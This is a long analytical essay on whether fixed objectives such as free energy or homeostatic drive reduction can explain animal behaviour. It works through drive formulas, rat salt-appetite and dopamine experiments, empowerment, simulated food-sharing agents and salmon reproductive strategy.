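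Van Es and Kirchhoff find no sharp difference between living and nonliving things in the principle's own terms. Active states don't separate the two, because the pebble has them too. Friston has suggested that a living system's internal states vary much more than those of an inert object. But van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a whole shingle beach, with thousands of stones responding to waves and weather, also varies a great deal. By Friston's criterion, life would be a matter of degree, and some beaches might count as being as alive as bacteria.

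So they borrow their answer, operational closure, from enactivism. A cell is operationally closed because its metabolism and membrane keep each other going. For the pebble they list the flow of water, the presence of other hard stones, the movement of the pebble and the wearing down of its surface. Water moves the pebble, and the movement wears it down, but the wearing down doesn't sustain the flow of water or anything else on the list, so the pebble isn't operationally closed.

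This separates cells from pebbles clearly, but the distinction comes entirely from operational closure and precariousness. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest that we can express closure as a set of linked Markov blankets, much as Kiverstein and colleagues do. Even if that succeeds, the notation will express a distinction that biologists first drew by tracing which processes depend on which.

Another of their examples, an egg-and-spoon race, shows why this matters for the normative sense of "describe". The runner keeps the forces on the egg within narrow limits. We can treat the egg as the system, the spoon as its sensory states and the runner as its environment. The egg stays within its usual states as successfully as any organism, but the runner does all the regulating, and nothing in the egg depends on the egg's own activity.

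Van Es and Kirchhoff also concede that organisms are in a steady state only approximately, or for limited periods. They give a butterfly that has just left its cocoon as an extreme case.

### Dropping the steady state

In papers from 2022 and 2023 that Bogotá describes, Friston, Ramstead and others developed a later version that doesn't assume a steady state. It assigns probabilities to whole paths through the possible states instead of to the states themselves. The surprise of a path is its *action*, a term from physics, and the path of least action is the most probable one.

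A caterpillar that has become a butterfly never returns to its earlier states, so it has no steady state. Turning into a butterfly can still be the most probable path for a caterpillar, and the same goes for ageing and for a child learning to walk. The version of the theory based on probable paths therefore answers the critique insofar as it concerns constant probabilities, and Bogotá is right that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer were criticising the older formulation.

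But the path version still requires the modeller to choose which states a path can run through, so it doesn't answer the argument from historical change. It also keeps the Markov blanket, so the objection about self-production still applies.

It also has its own drawback, because every system tends to follow its most probable path, even one that is falling apart. If a starling has had no food for days in freezing weather, its most probable path leads to death, and if it dies, it has followed that path as closely as a well-fed bird that survives has followed its own. To say that something has gone wrong for the dying bird, we have to compare its path with those of healthy starlings, so we again have to specify what kind of creature it is and what it needs.

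Bogotá concludes that the free energy principle and enactivism can work together if the principle is used to model what enactivism explains, and suggests that the principle's proponents should probably use enactivism as their guide if they want to study life and mind. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the claim that free energy alone explains why an organism's surroundings matter to it.

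### Objective or redescription

As a claim about everything that persists, the free energy principle only redescribes persistence, since it amounts to the claim that things which last are usually found in the states in which they last. No observation of an animal could contradict this, because an animal with unusual habits has different usual states. Strictly, free energy does qualify as an objective, because it assigns a number to each situation. In the behavioural sense, it describes every living thing, but it describes non-living things such as pebbles equally well.

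A particular model built on the principle can be much more specific than the principle itself. A biologist might measure how quickly a mudskipper's gills dry out in humid and dry air, use those measurements to set the model's preferences, and predict how long the fish will stay on the mud in different weather. The model's objective would be substantive because the prediction could be wrong. However, most of its content would come from the gill measurements, and a reward function based on the same measurements might make the same prediction.

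The value active inference places on learning could distinguish it from an ordinary reward. A reward maximiser explores when the information might lead to more reward later. An agent that minimises expected free energy also places some value on information that will never be useful to it. If researchers fixed an animal's preferences in advance, they could test whether it gives up food for information that can't affect its future meals, and whether it gives up as much as the model predicts. Even a successful test wouldn't explain why running out of food is bad for the animal, and that explanation has to come from its body.

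## Bodily needs as the source of reward

In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body nearer to its set points. The psychologist Clark Hull similarly argued in the 1940s that animals repeat whatever reduces their needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) expresses this idea mathematically and combines it with reinforcement learning. In this model, an animal can also learn to value cues and actions that lead to food or water only later.

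Keramati and Gutkin complain that theories of learning tend to be circular, because they assume that animals seek reward and define reward as whatever animals seek. The reward that gives a starling 1 for whatever it does is an extreme case. But researchers can measure body temperature or blood sugar without watching what an animal chooses, so the claim that animals seek a reward defined by those measurements could turn out to be wrong.

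### Drive and reward

*Drive* is a single number for how far the body is from its set points. For each bodily variable, take the gap between the set point and the present level, and combine the gaps as follows:

D = (sum of |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m), with n > m > 1

The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a later review of the theory, uses the same formula but swaps the letters n and m.

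Suppose n = 4 and m = 3, and a starling's energy is 10 units below its set point while everything else is normal. Its drive is 10^(4/3), or about 21.5. Food worth 2 units cuts the deficit to 8 and the drive to 16, so the food earns a reward of about 5.5. The same food earns different amounts when the bird's body is in a different condition:

| Energy deficit | Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward for food worth 2 |
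|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 21.54 | 16.00 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.55 | 4.33 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 27.14 | 24.16 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.52 | −2.5 |

Food is less rewarding when a bird is less hungry or when it is also thirsty, and it becomes a punishment when the bird is already full. The same formula gives all three results. For hunger and thirst, this answers the enactivist claim that an objective fixed in advance can't keep up with an organism's changing standards.

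Because the exponent n is larger than the exponent m, drive climbs faster the further a level is from its set point, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier bird. Because m is larger than 1, one unmet need lowers the value of meeting another. If m were 1, the needs would add up, and thirst would leave the value of food unchanged. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which animals short of calcium lost some of their appetite for phosphorus, and others in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour.

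The formula also favors caution. At an energy deficit of 10, a certain meal worth 2 gives a reward of 5.5, while an even chance of a meal worth 4 or nothing gives an average reward of 5.3, so the bird should take the certain meal.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that we can write drive as surprise, but we can also write any list of scores that way. Their version adds a claim about which bodily measurements the scores depend on.

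### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The main mathematical result is that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, and γ for the discount factor. The discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Likewise, D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. For an endless sequence in which drive never grows beyond some limit, this gives

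discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing the reward is equivalent to minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, but the same cancellation works for endless paths.

Unlike a reward for survival alone, this reward also gives the bird a warning it can learn from, because drive rises well before death.

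The result fails without discounting. If the discount factor γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Suppose one starling's drive runs 20, 10, 0, 0, 0, while another's runs 20, 30, 40, 20, 0. The second bird nearly starves, but both receive a total reward of 20. If γ is 0.9, the first receives 19 and the second about 11.8.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and they offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. This conclusion is too strong because it depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, the two birds would score −10 and −90 with no discounting, so the first would do better. Very steep discounting can also harm the body, since the animal would accept a large deficit tomorrow for a little relief today.

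### Taste as an estimate of what the body will get

Food takes time to digest, so an animal that waited for its drive to fall would learn slowly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how the food will affect its body, and computes the reward from that estimate.

They support this with an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group took up the yellow key. Yet in related tests, the animals stopped working for water after the same total amount by either route. Water in the stomach satisfied their thirst, but they didn't learn to peck the new key for it. This is a serious problem for Hull's original theory. The estimate solves it because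 water that the animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero. It would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

These estimates can't all be inborn. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

But if an animal relies on wrong estimates, Keramati and Gutkin's theorem no longer guarantees a stable body. To model overeating, they add extra reward for very tasty food, which keeps the simulated animal eating past its set point. This fits the behaviour, but the reward no longer equals the fall in drive, and a modeller who can add a bonus for any food an animal overeats can fit any amount of overeating.

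### Learned tolerance to alcohol

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, lowers body temperature. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue followed by an ethanol injection every day, and measured their temperature. On the first day, the rats' temperature fell well below normal, but this fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. After four sessions without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection cooled the rats more than the last one had.

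A thermostat could not do this, because the rats' temperature was normal when the cue appeared. Drive reduction can explain it if the animal looks ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that ethanol will lower a rat's temperature by 2 units for two hours, and that the rat can raise it by 1 unit an hour beforehand and keep up the effort. If the rat does nothing, its drive is 0 in the first hour and about 2.5 in each of the next two, a total of about 5. If it warms up, it is 1 unit too hot for the first hour and 1 unit too cold for the next two, so its drive is 1 in each hour. Warming up therefore lowers the total to 3, even though it raises the drive in the first hour.

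Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. However, the simulation gave them only two options, warming up or doing nothing, so it shows that the response reduces drive over the day, but not that rats learn it *because* it reduces drive. A reflex that the cue had come to trigger, as a bell triggers salivation in a trained dog, would produce much the same curves. Keramati and Gutkin suggest a better test, which is whether animals will learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Pressing a lever isn't a built-in response to cold, so a reflex wouldn't explain it.

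### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The ethanol rats had days to learn. A more striking experiment tested what rats do the first time they have a particular need. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so almost none has ever been short of it. Very salty water normally disgusts them, but they like it when their bodies lack sodium.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained rats with three metal levers. After one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted 9% salt water, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

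After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though they had only ever found the taste of strong salt disgusting. Their response to the sugar lever stayed the same, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable.

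Later that day, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the salt water again. The rats now licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar, but the lever was no more attractive than before they tasted the salt. Some days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the strong salt water since.

Robinson and Berridge note that the rats already knew a metal lever could lead to sugar, which may have made it easier for them to treat another lever as attractive. But that wouldn't explain why their response to the salt lever changed and their response to the third lever didn't.

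### Whether the rat must first taste the reward

Many reinforcement learning models store one value for each cue or action and adjust it after each experience. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −3 and each experience moves this value a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. If salt is now worth +3, the value rises to −2.4 after one taste and becomes positive only after seven. The rats in the test got no salt, so the value would have risen towards 0 without ever becoming positive, which means a model of this kind can't explain what they did.

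Adding the body's sodium level to the state doesn't help either. The rat would then store one value for "lever, enough salt" and another for "lever, short of salt". The second would still be at its starting value, because the rat had never been in that state. If that value was 0, the rat should have been indifferent to the lever, but the rat gnawed it.

Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, built a homeostatic model of salt appetite in which preferences take some time to change. They admit that the model may need an extra mechanism to account for an immediate switch, and suggest one based on brainstem neurons that normally suppress salt appetite. If a lack of sodium lifted this suppression, the animal could start seeking salt without learning anything new. That could explain a sudden increase in appetite, but it is less clear that it could make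 a rat approach something it had learned to avoid.

The drive formula can explain the switch if the rat stores what the lever predicts and works out the value when it sees the lever. Suppose the lever predicts 2 units of salt. The formula gives a reward of −2.5 for a rat at its set point and +5.5 for a rat with a deficit of 10. The rat needs to learn only that the lever predicts salt. It doesn't have to learn that salt is good when sodium is low, but this requires its brain to already contain something equivalent to the drive formula for salt. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their theory that works this way. That version would also account for the ethanol rats, provided they predict how the cue will end.

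Robinson and Berridge favour a different theory, *incentive salience*, in which a cue's power to attract depends on both what the animal has learned and the current state of its brain. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes both food and the signs of food more attractive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* expresses the theory in equations that let the body's state change the value of a salt cue without relearning. Keramati and Gutkin object that the theory can't explain the ethanol result, because the rats' temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so they had no bodily need that would make it more attractive.

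Other experiments suggest that rats don't always work out values on the spot. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the salt result with work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. In one of their experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water is especially good when you're thirsty. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever.

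If rats always applied the drive formula to whatever they expected, the thirsty ones should have gone for the lever immediately. The LessWrong post proposes that the delay between the lever and the reward matters. The Dead Sea lever stayed out for 8 seconds and salt followed at once, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. The post suggests that inborn circuits deep in the brain respond to predictions about the next few seconds, while more distant steps depend on values the animal has learned from experience.

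A finding by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but they didn't often open the flap to get the food. They seemed to use an old value for the lever and a current one for the flap. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain the difference, but according to the post, a later experiment that varied the delay more carefully produced a similar pattern.

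So a learner that must first taste the new reward can explain some of a rat's behaviour, but not the instant switch. In the mechanistic sense of "describe", the drive formula at best describes one of two systems that guide the rat. In the behavioural sense, a defender can say that the thirsty rats had the right objective and pursued it badly, as Bowling and colleagues say of people. But this defence would be more convincing if it predicted which actions a rat will get wrong, as the proposal about delays does.

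### Salt, water and dopamine

Uchida and colleagues also applied the drive formula to two needs at once. Their simulated mice could drink water, drink salt water or do nothing, and they behaved much as real mice had. The simulated mice short of sodium drank mostly salt water, and those short of water drank mostly plain water, with some salt water. Those short of both drank a lot of each, and those short of neither drank little.

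The model also reproduced the finding that mice short of sodium drank less salt water if they had a constant salty taste in their mouths, but no less after researchers had put salt water directly into their stomachs. In the model, the constant taste rewards the mouse whether it drinks or not, so drinking has less of an advantage. This agrees with the idea that reward depends on an estimate from taste. However, Uchida and colleagues took the exponents from earlier work without testing them, and assumed that sodium and water count equally, which they say may not be true of real animals.

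If drive reduction also describes the mechanism, some brain signal should track it. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release in short bursts. Many neuroscientists think these bursts signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If reward is the fall in drive, the bursts should depend on the animal's bodily needs.

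A rat's need for sodium changes how its dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* recorded these neurons in rats tasting a salty solution. In rats with normal sodium levels, the neurons' activity fell below its usual rate. After sodium depletion, the same solution produced peaks in activity larger than those for sugar.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in more detail in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They used data from rats short of sodium that were given two bottles for ten minutes. Fourteen rats could choose between sodium chloride (table salt) and potassium chloride, and 15 between sodium chloride and lithium chloride. The rats largely ignored the potassium but drank about as much lithium as sodium, probably because the two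 taste alike to them. Duriez and colleagues adjusted a homeostatic model until its simulated rats also avoided potassium. They then checked whether the model's prediction errors matched dopamine measurements that hadn't been used to adjust it.

The model matched the rats well. Sodium and lithium produced a dopamine response in both, and potassium produced one in neither. In another experiment, five rats received ten squirts of salt water, and both their dopamine responses and the model's were smaller for the last five squirts than for the first five.

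This is weaker support than it seems. The modellers assumed that lithium and sodium taste the same, so it isn't surprising that both produced a response. Each comparison also involved only five or six rats, so the lack of a detectable difference between the model and the data doesn't show that they agree.

Learning could also explain the decline over ten squirts, because a prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes expected, even if the animal needs it as much as before. In the model, each squirt supplied about 0.38 units of sodium. If the set point was near the 212 units that Duriez and colleagues give for another of their simulations, ten squirts would have made up only about 2% of the shortfall. The decline would then have come almost entirely from learning to expect the salt, which ordinary reinforcement learning also predicts. The recorded change from suppression to peaks in dopamine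 neurons is better evidence that need matters.

The dopamine findings are also hard to reconcile with the Dead Sea result. Duriez and colleagues report that dopamine neurons seem to respond to a salt cue as a sign of reward only after the animal has encountered the cue and the salt many times while short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such experience. In separate rats, however, Robinson and Berridge found that the cue and the lack of sodium together activated brain regions linked to dopamine much more than the lack of sodium alone. Their method shows which cells were recently active, but not what the activity meant. Something other than a learned dopamine signal may therefore have driven the instant approach.

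Duriez and colleagues propose giving sodium-deficient rats only lithium chloride. Their model predicts that the rats will drink it at first, then stop as they learn that it doesn't relieve the deficiency. But lithium chloride also makes rats ill, so the researchers would have to rule out illness as the reason they stopped.

They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to observe the drive function. Neurons that respond to low sodium might be tracking either the sodium level or drive, and only tracking drive would show that the brain combines the body's needs as the formula requires.

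### Who chooses the set points and exponents

A critic can object that the formula is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Suppose a starling has an energy deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 5, and must choose between 1 unit of food and 4 units of water. With n = 4 and m = 3, the food gives a reward of about 2.7 and the water 0.4. With n = 2 and m = 1.5, which the theory also allows, the food gives 2.6 and the water 3.3. The bird's body is the same in both cases, but the modeller's choice of exponents changes which option it should choose. The units matter too, because the modeller has to decide how much water counts for as much as a gram of fat.

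Keramati and Gutkin regard the set points and exponents as results of evolution, so they can reply that the modeller only has to find them. For set points, this is a good answer in principle, because a physiologist can measure a healthy bird's temperature without knowing anything about its choices. The exponents are harder to find because no instrument measures them directly. A researcher could estimate them from how a bird chooses between food and water on one day, then use them to predict its choices when it is colder or thirstier. If those predictions were accurate, the exponents would not be arbitrary.

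But the studies so far haven't done this. Duriez and colleagues estimated the set point from the rats' behaviour, and Uchida and colleagues borrowed their exponents. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the existing evidence, but it doesn't show that the theory is empty.

Some predictions also hold for a wide range of exponents:

- A large enough meal should be unpleasant, because it takes the animal past its set point. Theories that simply multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger predict that more is always better.
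- An animal offered one thing that helps its body and one that harms it, with no net effect, should take the helpful one first.
- Suppose a lever that used to deliver 1 gram of food suddenly delivers an eighth of a gram. The animal should press it in a quick burst to make up the shortfall, then settle at a new rate. A simple controller would go straight to the new rate.

### Set points that move

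The starling's changing mass shows that one fixed target can't always describe what a body does. In *allostasis*, the body anticipates what it will need and changes its targets or responses in advance. The critic asks what is left of a fixed objective if set points move in this way.

Yoshida and colleagues reply that a fixed set point can produce behaviour that looks like a moving one, because the animal plans ahead and its needs affect each other. They use fever as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infection pushes the immune system 6 units from its set point for four days. With n = 4 and m = 3, the drive is about 10.9 a day and 43.6 in total. If the animal runs a temperature 3 units above normal, its drive rises to 11.1 a day, but the infection is over in two days and the total is only 22.3. The animal should therefore have the fever. Its target temperature hasn't changed,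 although an observer who saw only the temperature might conclude that it had.

This reply is persuasive for fever, and the ethanol experiment has the same structure. The reply probably won't cover every case, though. Keramati and Gutkin themselves say that set points that adapt to experience might explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity, and Keramati and others later worked on a model of cocaine addiction along these lines.

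A moving set point is compatible with a single objective if a fixed rule sets it according to the state, such as the season or the food supply. However, an animal whose target moves can reduce its drive without improving its condition. With an energy deficit of 10, a starling that lowered its target by 2 units would receive a reward of 5.5, the same as if it had eaten. The theory must therefore assume that the animal can't change its targets at will. Sutton and Barto make a similar assumption about reward in general.

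Some physiologists doubt that the body has set points. They think that weight, for instance, may settle wherever eating and energy use balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that we can describe any such balance by a function that is lowest at the settling point, and treat that function as drive. This works mathematically, but it makes drive less informative, because we could then write a drive function for a system that doesn't regulate anything. A lake, for example, has a settling point at the level where inflow equals evaporation.

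### Why a need matters to the animal

Enactivists can accept all these measurements and still object that the drive function, like the thermostat equation, doesn't explain why a shortfall is bad for the animal.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews ways to give machines internal variables such as battery charge and heat, each with a preferred range and a penalty for leaving it. A designer chooses the ranges and how much each variable counts. Candia-Rivera thinks such variables could make machines more robust, but holds that today's embodied AI behaves "without genuine concern" because its objectives still come from outside.

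Defenders of the theory can reply that a rat dies without sodium. Duriez and colleagues define the set point as the state that gives the animal the best chance of survival, which explains why the set point is worth reaching. But the explanation comes from the rat's dependence on sodium, the kind of fact that enactivists call precariousness, and the formula presupposes this dependence. Survival is then the standard in the normative sense, and drive approximates it.

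The approximation can fail badly. A starling that needs 10 units of food to survive the night should gamble on an even chance of 16 units rather than take a certain 8. With n = 4 and m = 3, however, the drive formula gives a reward of about 19 for the certain 8 units and about 5 for the gamble. A starling that followed the formula would die overnight because it would choose the 8 units, which bring it as close as possible to its set point but are too few to keep it alive.

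A modeller could repair this by making drive rise steeply near the point of death. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that drive functions are compatible with the way an animal's chance of survival changes with its condition. But for the starling, the repaired function would have to reward reaching 10 units far more than getting close to it, which the original formula can't do with any exponents it allows. It would also predict different behaviour, with a bird gambling when it faces certain starvation but not when it is merely hungry. Researchers could test this by offering birds the same gamble on mild and cold nights.

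Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that the body has a system for regulating, such as food, water, warmth and salt. They leave open how to extend it to company and novelty, and they note that a parent may sacrifice its own bodily stability for its young.

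## Conduct that seems to go beyond bodily needs

Animals and people sometimes act when no bodily need is pressing, or in ways that leave one unmet. A well-fed rat explores a new cage, capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh, Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die, and prisoners on hunger strike refuse meals for weeks. A modeller can usually make a needs-based objective fit such conduct by adding something to it. The addition *predicts* the conduct if it also rules out other things the animal might have done, but only *accommodates* it if the modeller had to watch the animal first to choose the right numbers.

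### Exploration by an animal that needs nothing

If a rat is at all its set points, its drive is 0 and cannot go any lower. Exploring uses energy, so by the drive formula the rat should rest. A defender of the formula can answer that the rat looks ahead, since finding water today means it will spend less of tomorrow thirsty. If that is right, the rat should stop exploring once it has nothing useful left to learn. A modeller could instead add a need for novelty with its own set point, but the only way to measure that set point would be to watch how much the rat explores.

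Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose a less arbitrary addition. *Empowerment* is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the *mutual information* between them, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. If four actions lead to four distinct states, we can work out the action from the result, so empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the four actions lead to the same state, there are only three distinct results and empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. Empowerment is 0 for a trapped agent, whose actions all lead to the same state. It is also 0 for an agent whose actions all have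 the same random effects, because the resulting state varies but the agent can't control it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues use death to connect empowerment to homeostasis. A dead animal can do nothing that makes a difference, so its empowerment is 0. They define homeostasis broadly, as staying away from such states, and argue that the best way to keep doing this in an unpredictable world is to control as much of what matters as possible. Injury also reduces empowerment, since a rat with a broken leg has fewer options even if it is full. On this account, a sated rat explores because exploring gives it more options later.

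How well empowerment protects an animal depends on how far ahead the animal looks. Suppose a hedge offers a bird four distinct moves at each step and no danger, while an open field offers eight, with a 10% chance of death at each step whatever the bird does. If the bird looks one step ahead, the hedge is worth 2 bits and the field 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 bits, so it should risk the field. If it looks ten steps ahead, and every sequence of moves ends in a different place, the hedge is worth 20 bits. The field would be worth 30, but the bird has only a 35% chance of surviving that long, so the field is worth about 10.5 and the bird should choose the hedge. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that short and long horizons lead to different actions. Unless something independent fixes the horizon, a modeller can pick whichever one fits the animal's behaviour.

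Empowerment also gives an animal a reason to stay where it already has control, so it does not fully explain why an animal would enter a strange tunnel. In their glossary, Christov-Moore and colleagues add a second quantity to the definition, which is how accurately the agent expects to predict the results of its actions. This addition may explain why the animal enters, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to control.

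Christov-Moore and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, so all of this is argument. They cite simulations of a related objective, the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent makes its future path through states and actions as varied as possible. A dead agent's path has no variety, so the agent avoids dying even though it gets no reward for survival. The simulated agent went straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise moved about in varied ways. This resembles how hungry and sated animals behave, and it follows from a single rule that has no term for food or curiosity.

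An experiment on a real rat could test empowerment fairly easily. The rat would have access to two chambers with the same food and shelter. In one, levers would switch the lights on and off. In the other, the lights would change just as often, but the levers would do nothing. If the rat values control, it should prefer the first chamber even when it isn't hungry and knows both chambers well. A rat that only wanted novelty would have no reason to prefer either.

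### Care for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues think empowerment can also lead to care. If a bird's partner warns it of hawks, the bird keeps more of its own options open by keeping the partner alive. More speculatively, they suggest that because an agent learns what belongs to it partly by finding out what it can reliably predict and control, it may come to treat a well-coordinated partner as an extension of itself. This is plausible for partners that repay help, but less convincing for a parent who spends months feeding an infant that can't yet do anything useful in return.

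*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests whether agents that regulate their own bodies will help each other. Its simplest simulation is modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one could reach. One agent, the Possessor, has food and must choose at each step whether to eat or pass food to the other agent, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

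The Possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- One regulated only its own energy.
- One could also see the Partner's energy, but had no stake in it. Yoshida and Man call this *cognitive empathy*.
- One couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half the Partner's drive counted towards its own. They call this *affective empathy*, and the link between the two drives *homeostatic coupling*.
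- One had both kinds of empathy.

Over 20 training runs for each version, only the two versions in which the Possessor shared the Partner's hunger learned to keep both agents fed. A Possessor that could see the hunger without sharing it did no better than one that could do neither. The Possessor that shared the hunger without seeing it passed food constantly, whether or not the Partner needed it. The Possessor that both saw and shared the hunger passed food more often when the Partner needed it.

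We can see why from a single step. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor passes food, its own drive has a 10% chance of rising by about 2.9, an average increase of 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing in return, so it should always eat. With half the Partner's drive added to its own, passing food lowers its total by about 1.5, so it should share. If the weight were less than 0.1 instead of 0.5, a Possessor looking only one step ahead would never share.

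The same pattern appeared in two harder settings. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until its companion fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to a stuck companion.

Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave both agents the same fixed link between energy and a visible expression. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to the Partner. In the row of five positions, pairs without coupling survived about 350 steps on average. Coupled pairs survived about 2,150, or 2,600 to 2,800 if the Possessor also used the Partner's expression to decide what to do. But coupled pairs whose Possessor had never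 learned to read expressions still survived over 1,100 steps, and Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation for this.

Their main result is that noticing another's need isn't enough to make a self-regulating agent help. This counts somewhat against the idea that care grows out of self-maintenance alone. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a result of this kind as the most direct support for their account of care, but here the designers built concern for others into the drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues also make an argument about long-term options, which the simulations don't rule out. The Possessor's reward depended only on changes in drive, with no penalty when a run ended, so a Possessor without coupling lost nothing by letting the Partner die. A fairer test would give the Possessor a long life that the Partner's death would cut short.

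Coupling neatly extends the needs-based objective to care, but it does not yet predict care. Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5, and a modeller could choose a different one for each animal and companion. The biologist William Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection offers a way to fix the weight in advance. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. Selection should therefore favour helping if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss. The multiplier is a half for a child and an eighth for a first cousin. With weights like these, we can predict who will help whom, but the objective then becomes passing on genes, and bodily needs are only part of that.

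### Breeding that kills the parent

Pacific salmon stop eating when they leave the sea, swim upriver on their stored energy, spawn, and usually die within weeks. No combination of needs for food, warmth and salt explains this behaviour. A modeller could lower the fish's energy set point as it enters the river, or add a very strong need to spawn, but either change would only restate the behaviour already observed.

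*Fitness* offers a deeper objective. Roughly, it is an organism's success in leaving descendants. An animal can't collect fitness directly from a meal, so biologists use *reproductive value*, the number of offspring that an animal can expect to leave from now on. In the 1980s the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston developed models in which this value depends on the animal's bodily state. Write x for the state, which might include fat reserves, and t for the time:

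V(x, t) = the maximum, over the available actions, of [offspring produced now + chance of surviving × average V at the next step]

This is a reward function in the ordinary sense, with offspring as the reward. It also provides a basis for the weights that the drive formula leaves open. A gram of fat and a drink of water are each worth however much they raise V, so we can compare them. The starling that needs 10 units of food to survive the night has a V of 0 with 8 units, so it should take the gamble that it would refuse under the drive formula.

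The same reasoning can explain the salmon. Suppose a female can put all her energy into 3,000 eggs and die, or hold back a fifth of it, lay 2,400 eggs and perhaps return to lay another 3,000. If her chance of returning is 5%, holding back gives an average of 2,550 eggs, so she should use all her energy the first time. If it is 30%, holding back gives 3,300, so she should save some. The two plans give the same average at 20%. Salmon with a long, dangerous journey should therefore put more into their first spawning than salmon with an easy one. This prediction can be tested because researchers can estimate the chance of returning without knowing how the fish breed. Atlantic salmon, some of which survive to spawn again, are an obvious comparison.

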